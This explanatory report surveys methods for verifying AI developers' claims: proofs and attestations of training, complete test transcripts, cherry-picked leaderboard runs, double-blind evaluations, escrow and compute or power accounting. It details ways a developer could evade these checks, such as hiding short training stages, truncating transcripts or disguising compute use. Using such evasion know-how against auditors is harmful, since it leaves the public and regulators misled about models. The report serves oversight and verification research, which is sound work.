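*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by combining a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update with an exact replay of about 1% of the updates. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so the developer can't swap in different weights between updates without being detected. In a test with a 2-billion-weight model on two GPUs, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The method almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to tamper with a model. In the same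 comparison, the statistical test by Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data.

However, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of detection is 95% with 300 false updates but only about 10% with ten. The fingerprints don't help with Tarn's ten steps of textbooks, because the weights did pass through those states. The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer has full control of the machine.

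### Attested training

A developer can also provide signed evidence of how it trained a model, so the auditor doesn't have to re-run anything. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed statement that lists the datasets, code, software versions, settings and seeds for a training run, along with the hash of the resulting model. But Tarn would write the statement itself and could leave out the textbooks, just as it could leave a file out of a signed release. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a similar point about hash-linked records of reinforcement learning.

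Secure hardware could make such a statement harder to fake. Tarn would run train.py inside a trusted execution environment, and the attestation would include the hashes of the code, settings, data and finished weights. The auditor would check these hashes against the released files, which takes minutes. If Tarn had also trained on the textbooks, the data hash in the attestation would not match the hash of corpus.txt.

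Attested training has the same gap as attested serving, because train.py could download the textbooks from an ordinary server. The auditor has to read the code and confirm that the environment blocks or records every other input.

Large models train on thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the developer would have to attest each chip and protect the traffic between chips. Xia and colleagues describe AFTUNE, a fine-tuning system that does less work by using secure hardware to help check only a sample of the training. Sampling could again miss short undisclosed stages.

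Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doubt that attested hardware can support an international agreement, because only a few companies make it and rival governments may not trust them. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. Their objection matters less for a company like Tarn, because its customers already rely on the same chip makers for much else and may reasonably trust a chip maker more than they trust Tarn.

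### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the data, that a declared training program run on a dataset with a given hash produced weights with a given hash. If Tarn had also published corpus.txt, anyone could check whether its hash matched the dataset hash in the proof.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says it is substantially harder to prove how a model was trained than how it produced a single answer, because training is long, is often random and requires far more computation. It also describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer proves that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data or model, with a proof that the result is correct.

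The early systems worked only for very simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months to prove. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA can prove one step of a common, efficient kind of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. A short job of 200 steps would take about 14 hours to prove.

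In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the weights predict it. Although "PoT" stands for proof of training, the system doesn't prove how the weights were trained. Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations they measured. The proof is fast because it skips the training, so Tarn could pass with or without the textbooks. That makes the result more useful for checking claims about test scores.

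### A design for the largest models

Baker and colleagues estimated in a 2025 report that proving a large training run in zero knowledge would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they expect to add only about 2–10% to the developer's costs. It covers only pre-training and has six steps.

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every calculation in a training step and can stay secret.
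2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. The developer trains with software that always gives the same result on the same hardware. At every step, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate numbers from each layer of the network, linked in a chain.
4. An independent device on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic. Without such a witness, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
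5. The auditor chooses a step and some of its numbers at random. The developer recalculates the step from saved weights and proves that the chosen numbers match both the published hashes and the specification.
6. Each proof can also update a running total, such as the amount of computing used so far, and show that it is still below a declared limit.

Most of the saving comes from the fifth step, in which the GPUs redo the calculation outside the proof and the proof covers only a sample of the results. With 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from a table, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the table is about 1 in 10^20. This uses the spot-check formula, with single numbers in place of segments. The design would also check the rounded arithmetic that GPUs actually perform, rather than the simplified version that earlier systems proved.

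The estimated costs to the developer, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, have three parts.

| Part | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable calculations | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes improved software |
| Saving the last 100 sets of weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated from 81 terabytes of storage |

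The first figure is far below Gensyn's fivefold slowdown because this design needs repeatable results only on one type of hardware. It may still be too low for the largest models, because developers often split each layer across several GPUs, and the existing way to make that repeatable could add another 6–10%. The measured overhead also rose with the length of the text the model processed at once, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192.

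The 500,000-fold and 2–10% figures cover different work. The newer figure mostly covers the developer's preparations, and the auditor then proves only a sample of the run. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mixture of large and small checks that would cost about $326,000, including ten proofs of complete steps at roughly $14,000 each. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training.

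Undeclared data may be cheaper to find, because the auditor only has to check whether a step's input came from the committed dataset. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of detection if the developer secretly used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% extra. By the same formula, finding 0.01% extra would take about 46,000 checks. They estimate that a small check costs up to about $12, so the total would be up to about $550,000, plus whatever the developer spends on recreating the steps. That is expensive for an audit but less than 1% of the training budget. If the design works, an audit could detect Tarn's ten steps of textbooks.

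All of this is a projection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if several research fields make progress together. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, in zero knowledge, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. When they published, nobody had done this for a full language model using the arithmetic of real GPUs, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

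The design also leaves out several common ways of building large models. It doesn't yet cover training spread across several data centres, or the traffic between GPUs inside one machine. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because the specification can't list those choices in advance. It also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training examples. Instella-MoE, the unusually full release with six training stages, is a mixture-of-experts model and ends with reinforcement learning, so the design wouldn't cover it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these cases later without starting again. Until they do, a developer could hide a dataset by using it in a later stage of training that the design doesn't cover.

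## Are the published test results and transcripts complete?

A company that can prove how it trained a model can still mislead people about how the model behaves. Suppose Tarn reports that its chatbot failed 41 of 300 tests, and publishes the exchanges in transcripts.txt. Tarn may have run the tests several times and left out the worse results, such as those from the second round of tests on the company laptop. It may have shortened the transcripts or published only some of them. Or it may have tested a different version from the one its customers use. An auditor has to check for each of these problems separately, because a full transcript of one run gives no information about other runs.

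### Choosing the best of several runs

Leaving out runs can improve a score even if nobody changes the model. The number of failures in Tarn's tests varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the model fails 41 tests on average and Tarn runs the whole set ten times, its best run will typically have about 32 failures. With 27 runs, the best will have about 29. Tarn could publish only its best run, with complete and genuine transcripts.

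Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model, and that only the version each developer chose to release appeared on the leaderboard. In random contests collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 in testing for the site's separate picture leaderboard.

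Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of these private models, so they measured the advantage of testing many versions by entering models of their own. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. Its summary of the findings gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

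LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlapped. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It did promise that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Willison complained that the site's earlier replies on social media had skipped the main point, that developers could pick the highest score and leave the others unpublished.

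The criticism still holds even though the margins overlap, because a developer who enters twice can keep the luckier score. The argument about new votes is better, because they gradually correct a lucky score, but only in a test that continues after release. Tarn's 300 tests are over, so nothing would correct its lucky run. The public also can't learn from new votes how the discarded versions did.

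Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows private testing. Arena shares the results of an anonymous test only with the developer, who can also withdraw the model early. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on how many versions a developer can test at once.

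### Swapped models and shortened transcripts

Meta also entered a different version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard from the one people could download, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena later explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version. Arena now requires developers who offer a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. A hash of the weights and settings would be easier to check than a written confirmation, at least if the developer publishes the weights.

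An auditor can start checking for missing transcripts by counting them. Tarn's 300 tests should produce 300 numbered transcripts, and the marks should add up to 41 failures. This works only if the developer states how many questions there were, and some may not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, suggests that some developers could improve their reports just by adding details like the number of questions.

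The auditor should then check that each transcript includes the system prompt, every call to an outside tool with its result, and the whole answer, including any reasoning the model wrote first. If an answer stops in mid-sentence, the model may have reached its length limit, or Tarn may have cut the text. The auditor can usually tell which by checking the limit in the settings. If the weights are public and the service supports exact replay, the auditor can also regenerate the answer and compare it with the published one.

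A developer with a million transcripts may reasonably publish only a sample. As with training records, it should commit to all of them before a public random number determines the sample. The same spot-check formula gives the chance of catching a fault.

Publishing only the overall score hides how well the model works for different groups. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a facial recognition system. Its overall accuracy may be correct, but the individual results could show that it works much better on white and male faces.

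### Tang's three steps

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a three-step method for outsiders to check the tests in a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. SpaceXAI had recently invited Tang to help it publish X's For You feed. Tang was concerned that outsiders can't confirm that the tested system is the one they use, or that the transcript is complete.

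1. Each deployed version of a model has a hash in its name, and the developer runs it in a way that allows exact replay.
2. The developer runs the system card's tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The permanent record includes complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places a copy of the deployed model in escrow, for release on a schedule fixed in advance. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs can show that the model produced particular answers.

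The hash in the chatbot's name helps detect swapped models. If the test record contains the same hash, Tarn has committed to the claim that the chatbot runs the tested model, and a replay could expose a lie. As with any version record, the hash should also cover the system prompt and filters.

The recording addresses shortened transcripts, and the escrow makes it possible to check both later. None of the steps requires Tarn to disclose how many times it ran the tests.

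### Recording a test inside secure hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype similar to Tang's second step. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and a marking program. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with an attestation that includes hashes of the model, questions and program. When a customer later asks the model a question, another TEE can attest that the answer came from the tested model.

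The researchers tested the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their TEE couldn't use a GPU, so they ran the model on ordinary processors and compressed its weights to 4 bits each. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The TEE can attest that it made the compressed copy from the original, but if customers use the original, the developer has still tested a slightly different model from the one they use.

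Schnabl and colleagues report that 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE, and $0.12 on a GPU. The full set-up therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They describe the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure leaves out the cost of the TEE itself. They expected GPUs with secure modes to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

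Newer hardware seems to have done better. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight GPUs. Secure mode made the model about 7% slower in ordinary use and about 33% slower when auditors also recorded its internal signals. The larger slowdown came mostly from the recording tool, which makes the processor and GPU exchange many more encrypted messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the secure platform, but the think tank Pour Demain carried out the audit experiment.

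The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues publishes only the overall result. To meet Tang's standard, the TEE would also have to put a hash of the full transcripts in the log, and someone would need permission to read the transcripts.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

Google used a similar set-up in August 2026 for one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the test questions secret from the developer, so that they can't end up in the training data, and the weights secret from the evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with reserved questions from MLCommons, a group that maintains shared AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. Google saw neither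 the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which made the software that coordinated the test.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Each side checks a signed hash of the software in the TEE and uploads its own files and code. The software runs the code only after both sides approve it. A side can hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

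Google could not fully follow this plan because rewriting Gemini's software to use only functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

The evaluators also had little independent evidence of which model they were testing. Google streamed the weights into the TEE at the start, and the technical report describes no check that they matched the weights behind the public Gemini service. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the secure operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google also supplied the computers, and its own service signed and verified the attestation.

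The pilot still kept the questions more secret than an ordinary service would, where an evaluator has to send its questions to the developer in readable form and trust the developer not to keep them. But the pilot provides much weaker evidence that the tested model is the one customers use. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the problems with the code, the builds and the attestation, and plan to work on them.

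AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves, so they didn't have to rely on transcripts chosen by Google. The public has much less evidence, because the technical report explains the method but gives no scores.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

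### What an attestation can miss

A valid attestation doesn't guarantee that the system behaves as promised. The security company Trail of Bits found this when it audited a Meta system that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

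In some cases, the system loaded information after the hardware had computed its hash, or used information that the hash never covered, so a malicious insider could have changed how the system behaved without changing the attestation. In another case, the system accepted the hardware's own report of which security updates it had, which a compromised machine could misreport. The attestation also lacked a fresh random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have kept presenting its old attestation as new.

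An attested test record should include a random number chosen by the auditor and every setting that could change the result. The auditor should check the installed security updates against the chip maker's signed certificate. Outsiders need to be able to rebuild the software to tell what the software hash in the record stands for. Even then, a developer with physical access to the machines may be able to attack the hardware.

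Trail of Bits regards the problems as faults in implementation rather than in the basic idea, but expects other systems to repeat them. An attested record protects well against mistakes and casual dishonesty, but less well against a developer who owns the machines, has skilled engineers and has a serious failure to hide.

### Proving the answers mathematically

In 2024, South and colleagues built a system that applies zero-knowledge proofs to published test results for many types of model. The developer proves each answer separately and publishes the proofs with the results. The developer can also combine the proofs into a single proof of the overall score, which keeps the answers private. To save time, the developer can run the model first and prove its answers later, or prove an answer only when somebody challenges it.

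At the time, this was practical only for tiny models. For a small version of GPT-2 with 250,000 weights, proving a single token took 46 minutes. If each of Tarn's 300 questions had a one-token answer, the proofs would have taken nearly ten days. Proof systems have since become much faster, although the times in the table come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work.

| System | Model | What is proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
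|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, used by South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | One token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | The token after a 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

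The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last two rows come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). Proving 300 exchanges of 4,096 tokens with Sable would take under eight hours on one GPU and cost about $19. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

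Both new systems also change the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which is hard to prove exactly, so Sable proves the answers of a version that uses only whole numbers. On a sample of Wikipedia text, this version's top-ranked token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Scores on standard tests can still be close. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But a developer who proves its test results on the whole-number version and serves the ordinary one has again tested a different model from the one it serves.

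Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights of a much larger model, although that model uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default. Another setting checks every token of a reply, but uses a looser test for each one. If somebody cuts a reply short, the proof still passes, because the remaining text is a valid shorter reply. This is a serious gap for a completeness check, since the missing part of a transcript may be where the model did something harmful. Sable's proof covers the rule for when the model stops, so it would detect the cut.

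FlashProve can also produce only a limited number of proofs before it has to commit to the weights again. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

### Escrow, and a reveal that may never come

If Tarn's model eventually became public, anyone could compare its hash, replay the transcripts and repeat the tests. Repeating the tests could reveal cherry-picking. Suppose Tarn had published its best run of ten, with 32 failures, and outsiders later found that the model averages 41. One result like this wouldn't prove much, because about one run in 13 does that well by chance. If twenty separate tests were all this much better than the reruns, chance would be a very poor explanation. But Tang's escrow contains only the deployed model, so outsiders couldn't use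 it to learn about other versions that Tarn tested and discarded.

Tang does not specify who should hold the copy. If Tarn kept it, Tarn could delete it. A commercial escrow company would be more independent, but a valuable or dangerous model would make it a target for thieves. A government institute may have better security, though customers in other countries might not trust it. Tarn could also encrypt the copy and divide the key among five organisations so that any three could unlock it, but no single holder could leak the model or block its release.

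The holder should check the hash when the copy arrives, because Tarn could deposit the wrong file. A holder with only an encrypted copy can't do this, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) would have to decrypt the file, compute the hash and attest to the result. The deposit should also include the software, the system prompt and the settings. Even then, an exact replay might need a type of chip that has become hard to find.

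The schedule is harder to get right. Tang's example is to release the model once public models surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks. Release would then add little danger, but someone has to decide when the condition is met. If Tarn decides, it could keep adding risks to the list. Release could also be delayed for years if the model stays ahead in a single dangerous skill. A fixed date is harder to dispute, but the model might still be dangerous by then. It might be better to set a date on which the holder must either release the model or both publish a reason for the delay and let a confidential reviewer run the checks.

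If Tarn never reveals the file, outsiders have only its hash. Tarn's test record is then only as reliable as the TEE that made it, except for any answers Tarn has proved mathematically. If Tarn can postpone the reveal indefinitely, it also has little reason to be honest now. Even a punctual reveal may come after most customers have moved to a newer model, so it is more useful for deterring dishonesty than for protecting the people using the chatbot.

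### Counting every run

An attestation or a mathematical proof shows that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. Tarn could run the tests ten times on its own computers, choose the checkpoint and random seed with the best result, and then make a perfect record of an eleventh run inside a TEE. It could also make ten attested records and publish one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example from research, in which a team runs three studies and publishes only the one with positive results.

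One remedy is for Tarn to register each test before it begins by publishing hashes of the model, questions and marking program, along with the number of runs and the rule for deciding whether the model passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the types of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the developer decides whether to deploy the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists a draft protocol for registering AI tests, PREP-Eval, in its references.

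*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests a looser form, in which developers announce which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk but can change their interpretation later. This is sensible for risks that nobody understands well yet, but it also gives developers more room to explain away a bad result.

If Tarn registers ten runs and reports only one, anyone can see that nine are missing. Tarn could still do practice runs in secret before registering. These would be less useful if a public random number, drawn after registration, set the seed and selected the questions from a large pool. Tarn would then be unlikely to repeat a lucky practice result, though it could still have used the practice runs to pick the best of several checkpoints.

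The register should be an append-only log, which people can add to but not alter without detection. Each entry has a number and includes the hash of the entry before it. If Tarn deleted entry 6, the hash in entry 7 would no longer match the entry before it. Tarn could rewrite every later entry to repair the chain, but anyone who had saved the latest hash would notice the change. Outsiders should compare their saved hashes with each other from time to time, in case Tarn shows different logs to different people.

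A TEE can't reliably number the runs by itself. Those that Schnabl and colleagues used have no permanent storage, so a counter inside one would reset after each restart. An outside log should therefore issue a number before each run starts, and Tarn should have to post a result under that number even if the program crashes. Otherwise, Tarn could stop a run that was going badly and call it a technical fault. Tarn's report should give the result of every run, the average, and the reason for stopping any run early.

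Even a perfect log records only the runs that go through it. Tarn has its own copy of the weights, so it can test them on a computer that isn't connected to the log.

A developer can't run a test several times and report only the best score if somebody else holds the questions. In a double-blind test, the developer needs the evaluator for every run, so the evaluator can count them all. No model had been exposed to the MLCommons questions before AVERI used them to test Gemini. Google could have practised on similar questions, but it couldn't have tried those ones several times and picked the best score. Arena is in a similar position because all its contests take place on its own site. It could publish the score of every private version that gets enough votes for a stable rating.

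## Can anyone show that nothing else exists?

Two versions of Tarn could publish exactly the same eight files, even if one had nothing else and the other also had a stronger model that only its staff used. Any test of the files would give the same result for both companies. An auditor may find a trace of something missing, such as a settings file that names a dataset that isn't in the release, but finding no trace doesn't show that the release is complete. This makes exhaustiveness the hardest of the four questions. Even the published weights can hide something, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain a behaviour that no practical test will find.

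Evidence that nothing else exists has to come from resources the developer can't avoid using. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, a fast network and many staff. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that power use at Meta's data centre could change suddenly by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. If an auditor can account for all the developer's chips and what they did, none were left over to train another large model.

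### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how governments could use this reasoning to check on each other. They say an inspector has to confirm that declared uses of computing power were reported accurately and followed the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses, either in data centres the inspector already knows about or in hidden ones.

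The re-runs, replays and proofs that an auditor might apply to Tarn's training cover only declared computing, so they cannot show that nothing else exists. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for the easiest way round it. Even a flawless proof of how Tarn trained weights.bin would not rule out undeclared training in a second data centre if nobody had looked for one.

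One proposal has six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover the whole problem by itself, so that if one fails the others still work.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared computing | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips sign a record of every job they run | Much stronger chip security, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared jobs | Redesigned connections between chips, and a reliable way to analyse the traffic |
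| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and similar readings with what the declared jobs should need | Tamper-resistant sensors, secure computers to analyse the readings, and better estimates of what each job needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they know | Safe and regular contact between staff and inspectors |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Agreed limits on the questions |
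| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A capable intelligence agency, but little cooperation from the other side |

Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a determined government could get around the three technical layers. Chip security is the least ready. The chips that do the work would also report on it, and they belong to the party being inspected. If the existing chips turned out to be too insecure, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could add taps and sensors to existing data centres, but the strongest taps would need changes to hardware that chip makers keep secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for such a device but does not cover hidden computers elsewhere.

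The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a second model of the same size. But a company could share the secret only with a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs. Tarn's unpublished tests on the company laptop, for example, might have involved only one person.

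All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers a rival to Tarn's main model, but not most of the other things a release might leave out.

### A compute ledger

Compute accounting compares the computing power a developer had with the amount its declared work needed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for the total:

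operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is always well below 100% in training, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose Tarn declares one training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Tarn used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and reports 40% utilisation.

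| Ledger entry | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips can do at 40% utilisation | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Declared training run | 3.8 × 10^25 | 68 |
| Use shown in the records | 5.0 × 10^25 | 90 |
| Unexplained | 1.2 × 10^25 | 22 |

The unexplained amount is almost a third of the declared run, easily enough to train another substantial model. It could also have gone to failed experiments or to answering customers' questions. The gap gives the auditor a reason to ask Tarn for more records, but it doesn't prove that a hidden model exists.

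The result depends heavily on the figure for utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Days the declared run needs | Unexplained operations after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | None |
| 38% | 71 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 68 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 43% | 63 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 56% | 48 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

Tarn could therefore explain the whole gap by claiming that its utilisation was really 30%. That figure is within the range reported for other projects. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a much smaller project on 128 H100s, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 18–21% for a recent pre-training run on newer chips. The auditor could test Tarn's claim by running part of the declared job on similar chips and timing it.

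The opposite error is more dangerous. If the auditor accepts a utilisation of 40% when Tarn actually achieved 56%, the declared run took 48 days instead of 68. Tarn could have used the other 20 or so days for something else, and a ledger showing 68 days of use would still balance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors assume a high utilisation. Honest but less efficient developers would then have unexplained time in their ledgers, so inspectors might have to help them run their chips faster.

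Interruptions add more uncertainty. Meta recorded 466 of them in 54 days of training Llama 3, though it spent more than 90% of the time on useful work. If Tarn lost 10% of its 90 days to interruptions, the unexplained amount would fall from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to about 0.7 × 10^25.

None of this helps detect small jobs. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations could change how a model behaves, but it is 0.03% of Tarn's declared run and would take the whole cluster about 26 minutes. Meta found that midday heat changed its training speed by 1–2%. One percent of Tarn's declared run is enough computing for 38 of these fine-tuning runs, so the auditor would not notice one in the ledger.

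Tests take even less compute. If a model with 405 billion weights wrote 1,000 tokens in answer to each of Tarn's 300 test questions, it would need roughly 2.4 × 10^17 operations, or less than a tenth of a second of the cluster's time. But the ledger could balance even with the ten training steps with the textbooks included, because those steps would be part of the declared run.

Someone also has to supply the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies use their billing and allocation logs to work out each customer's total and report it to the US government or to accredited auditors twice a year. A cloud company has less reason than Tarn to hide Tarn's training, so its records are better evidence than Tarn's own. But Tarn could rent from several companies, and the auditor would have to find them all. If Tarn owned its chips, the auditor would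 need a source that Tarn didn't control, such as a power meter.

### Reading the power supply

During training, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to follow this rhythm, even when it drifts, with a meter on a building's power supply. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in a data centre that was supposed to be only answering users' questions, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they tested it only on simulated power readings, and other equipment with a similar cycle can also set it off.

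Measurements closer to the chip can be more precise. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU. A program that had learned what permitted work looked like detected all 188 periods in which training was mixed in with that work, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if someone was already training a model when the inspectors recorded the permitted work, the program can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without warning.

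These methods are most useful at a site where the developer says it does no training. Tarn trains openly, so merely detecting training at its main data centre would reveal nothing, but the meter could show that training continued for three weeks after the declared run ended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

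### Chips that keep samples of the weights

A power reading doesn't identify the model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a four-step method that could. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only a part of it. The software stores a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it.
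2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every large run.
3. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random, check them for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of a run that would have led to those weights. The inspectors test the transcript, for instance by re-running parts of it.

If Tarn had trained a second large model, some of its chips would hold hashes that didn't match any declared run. Tarn could refuse to explain them, but refusing would count against it. Inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory onwards, since Tarn could otherwise train the second model on chips they didn't know about.

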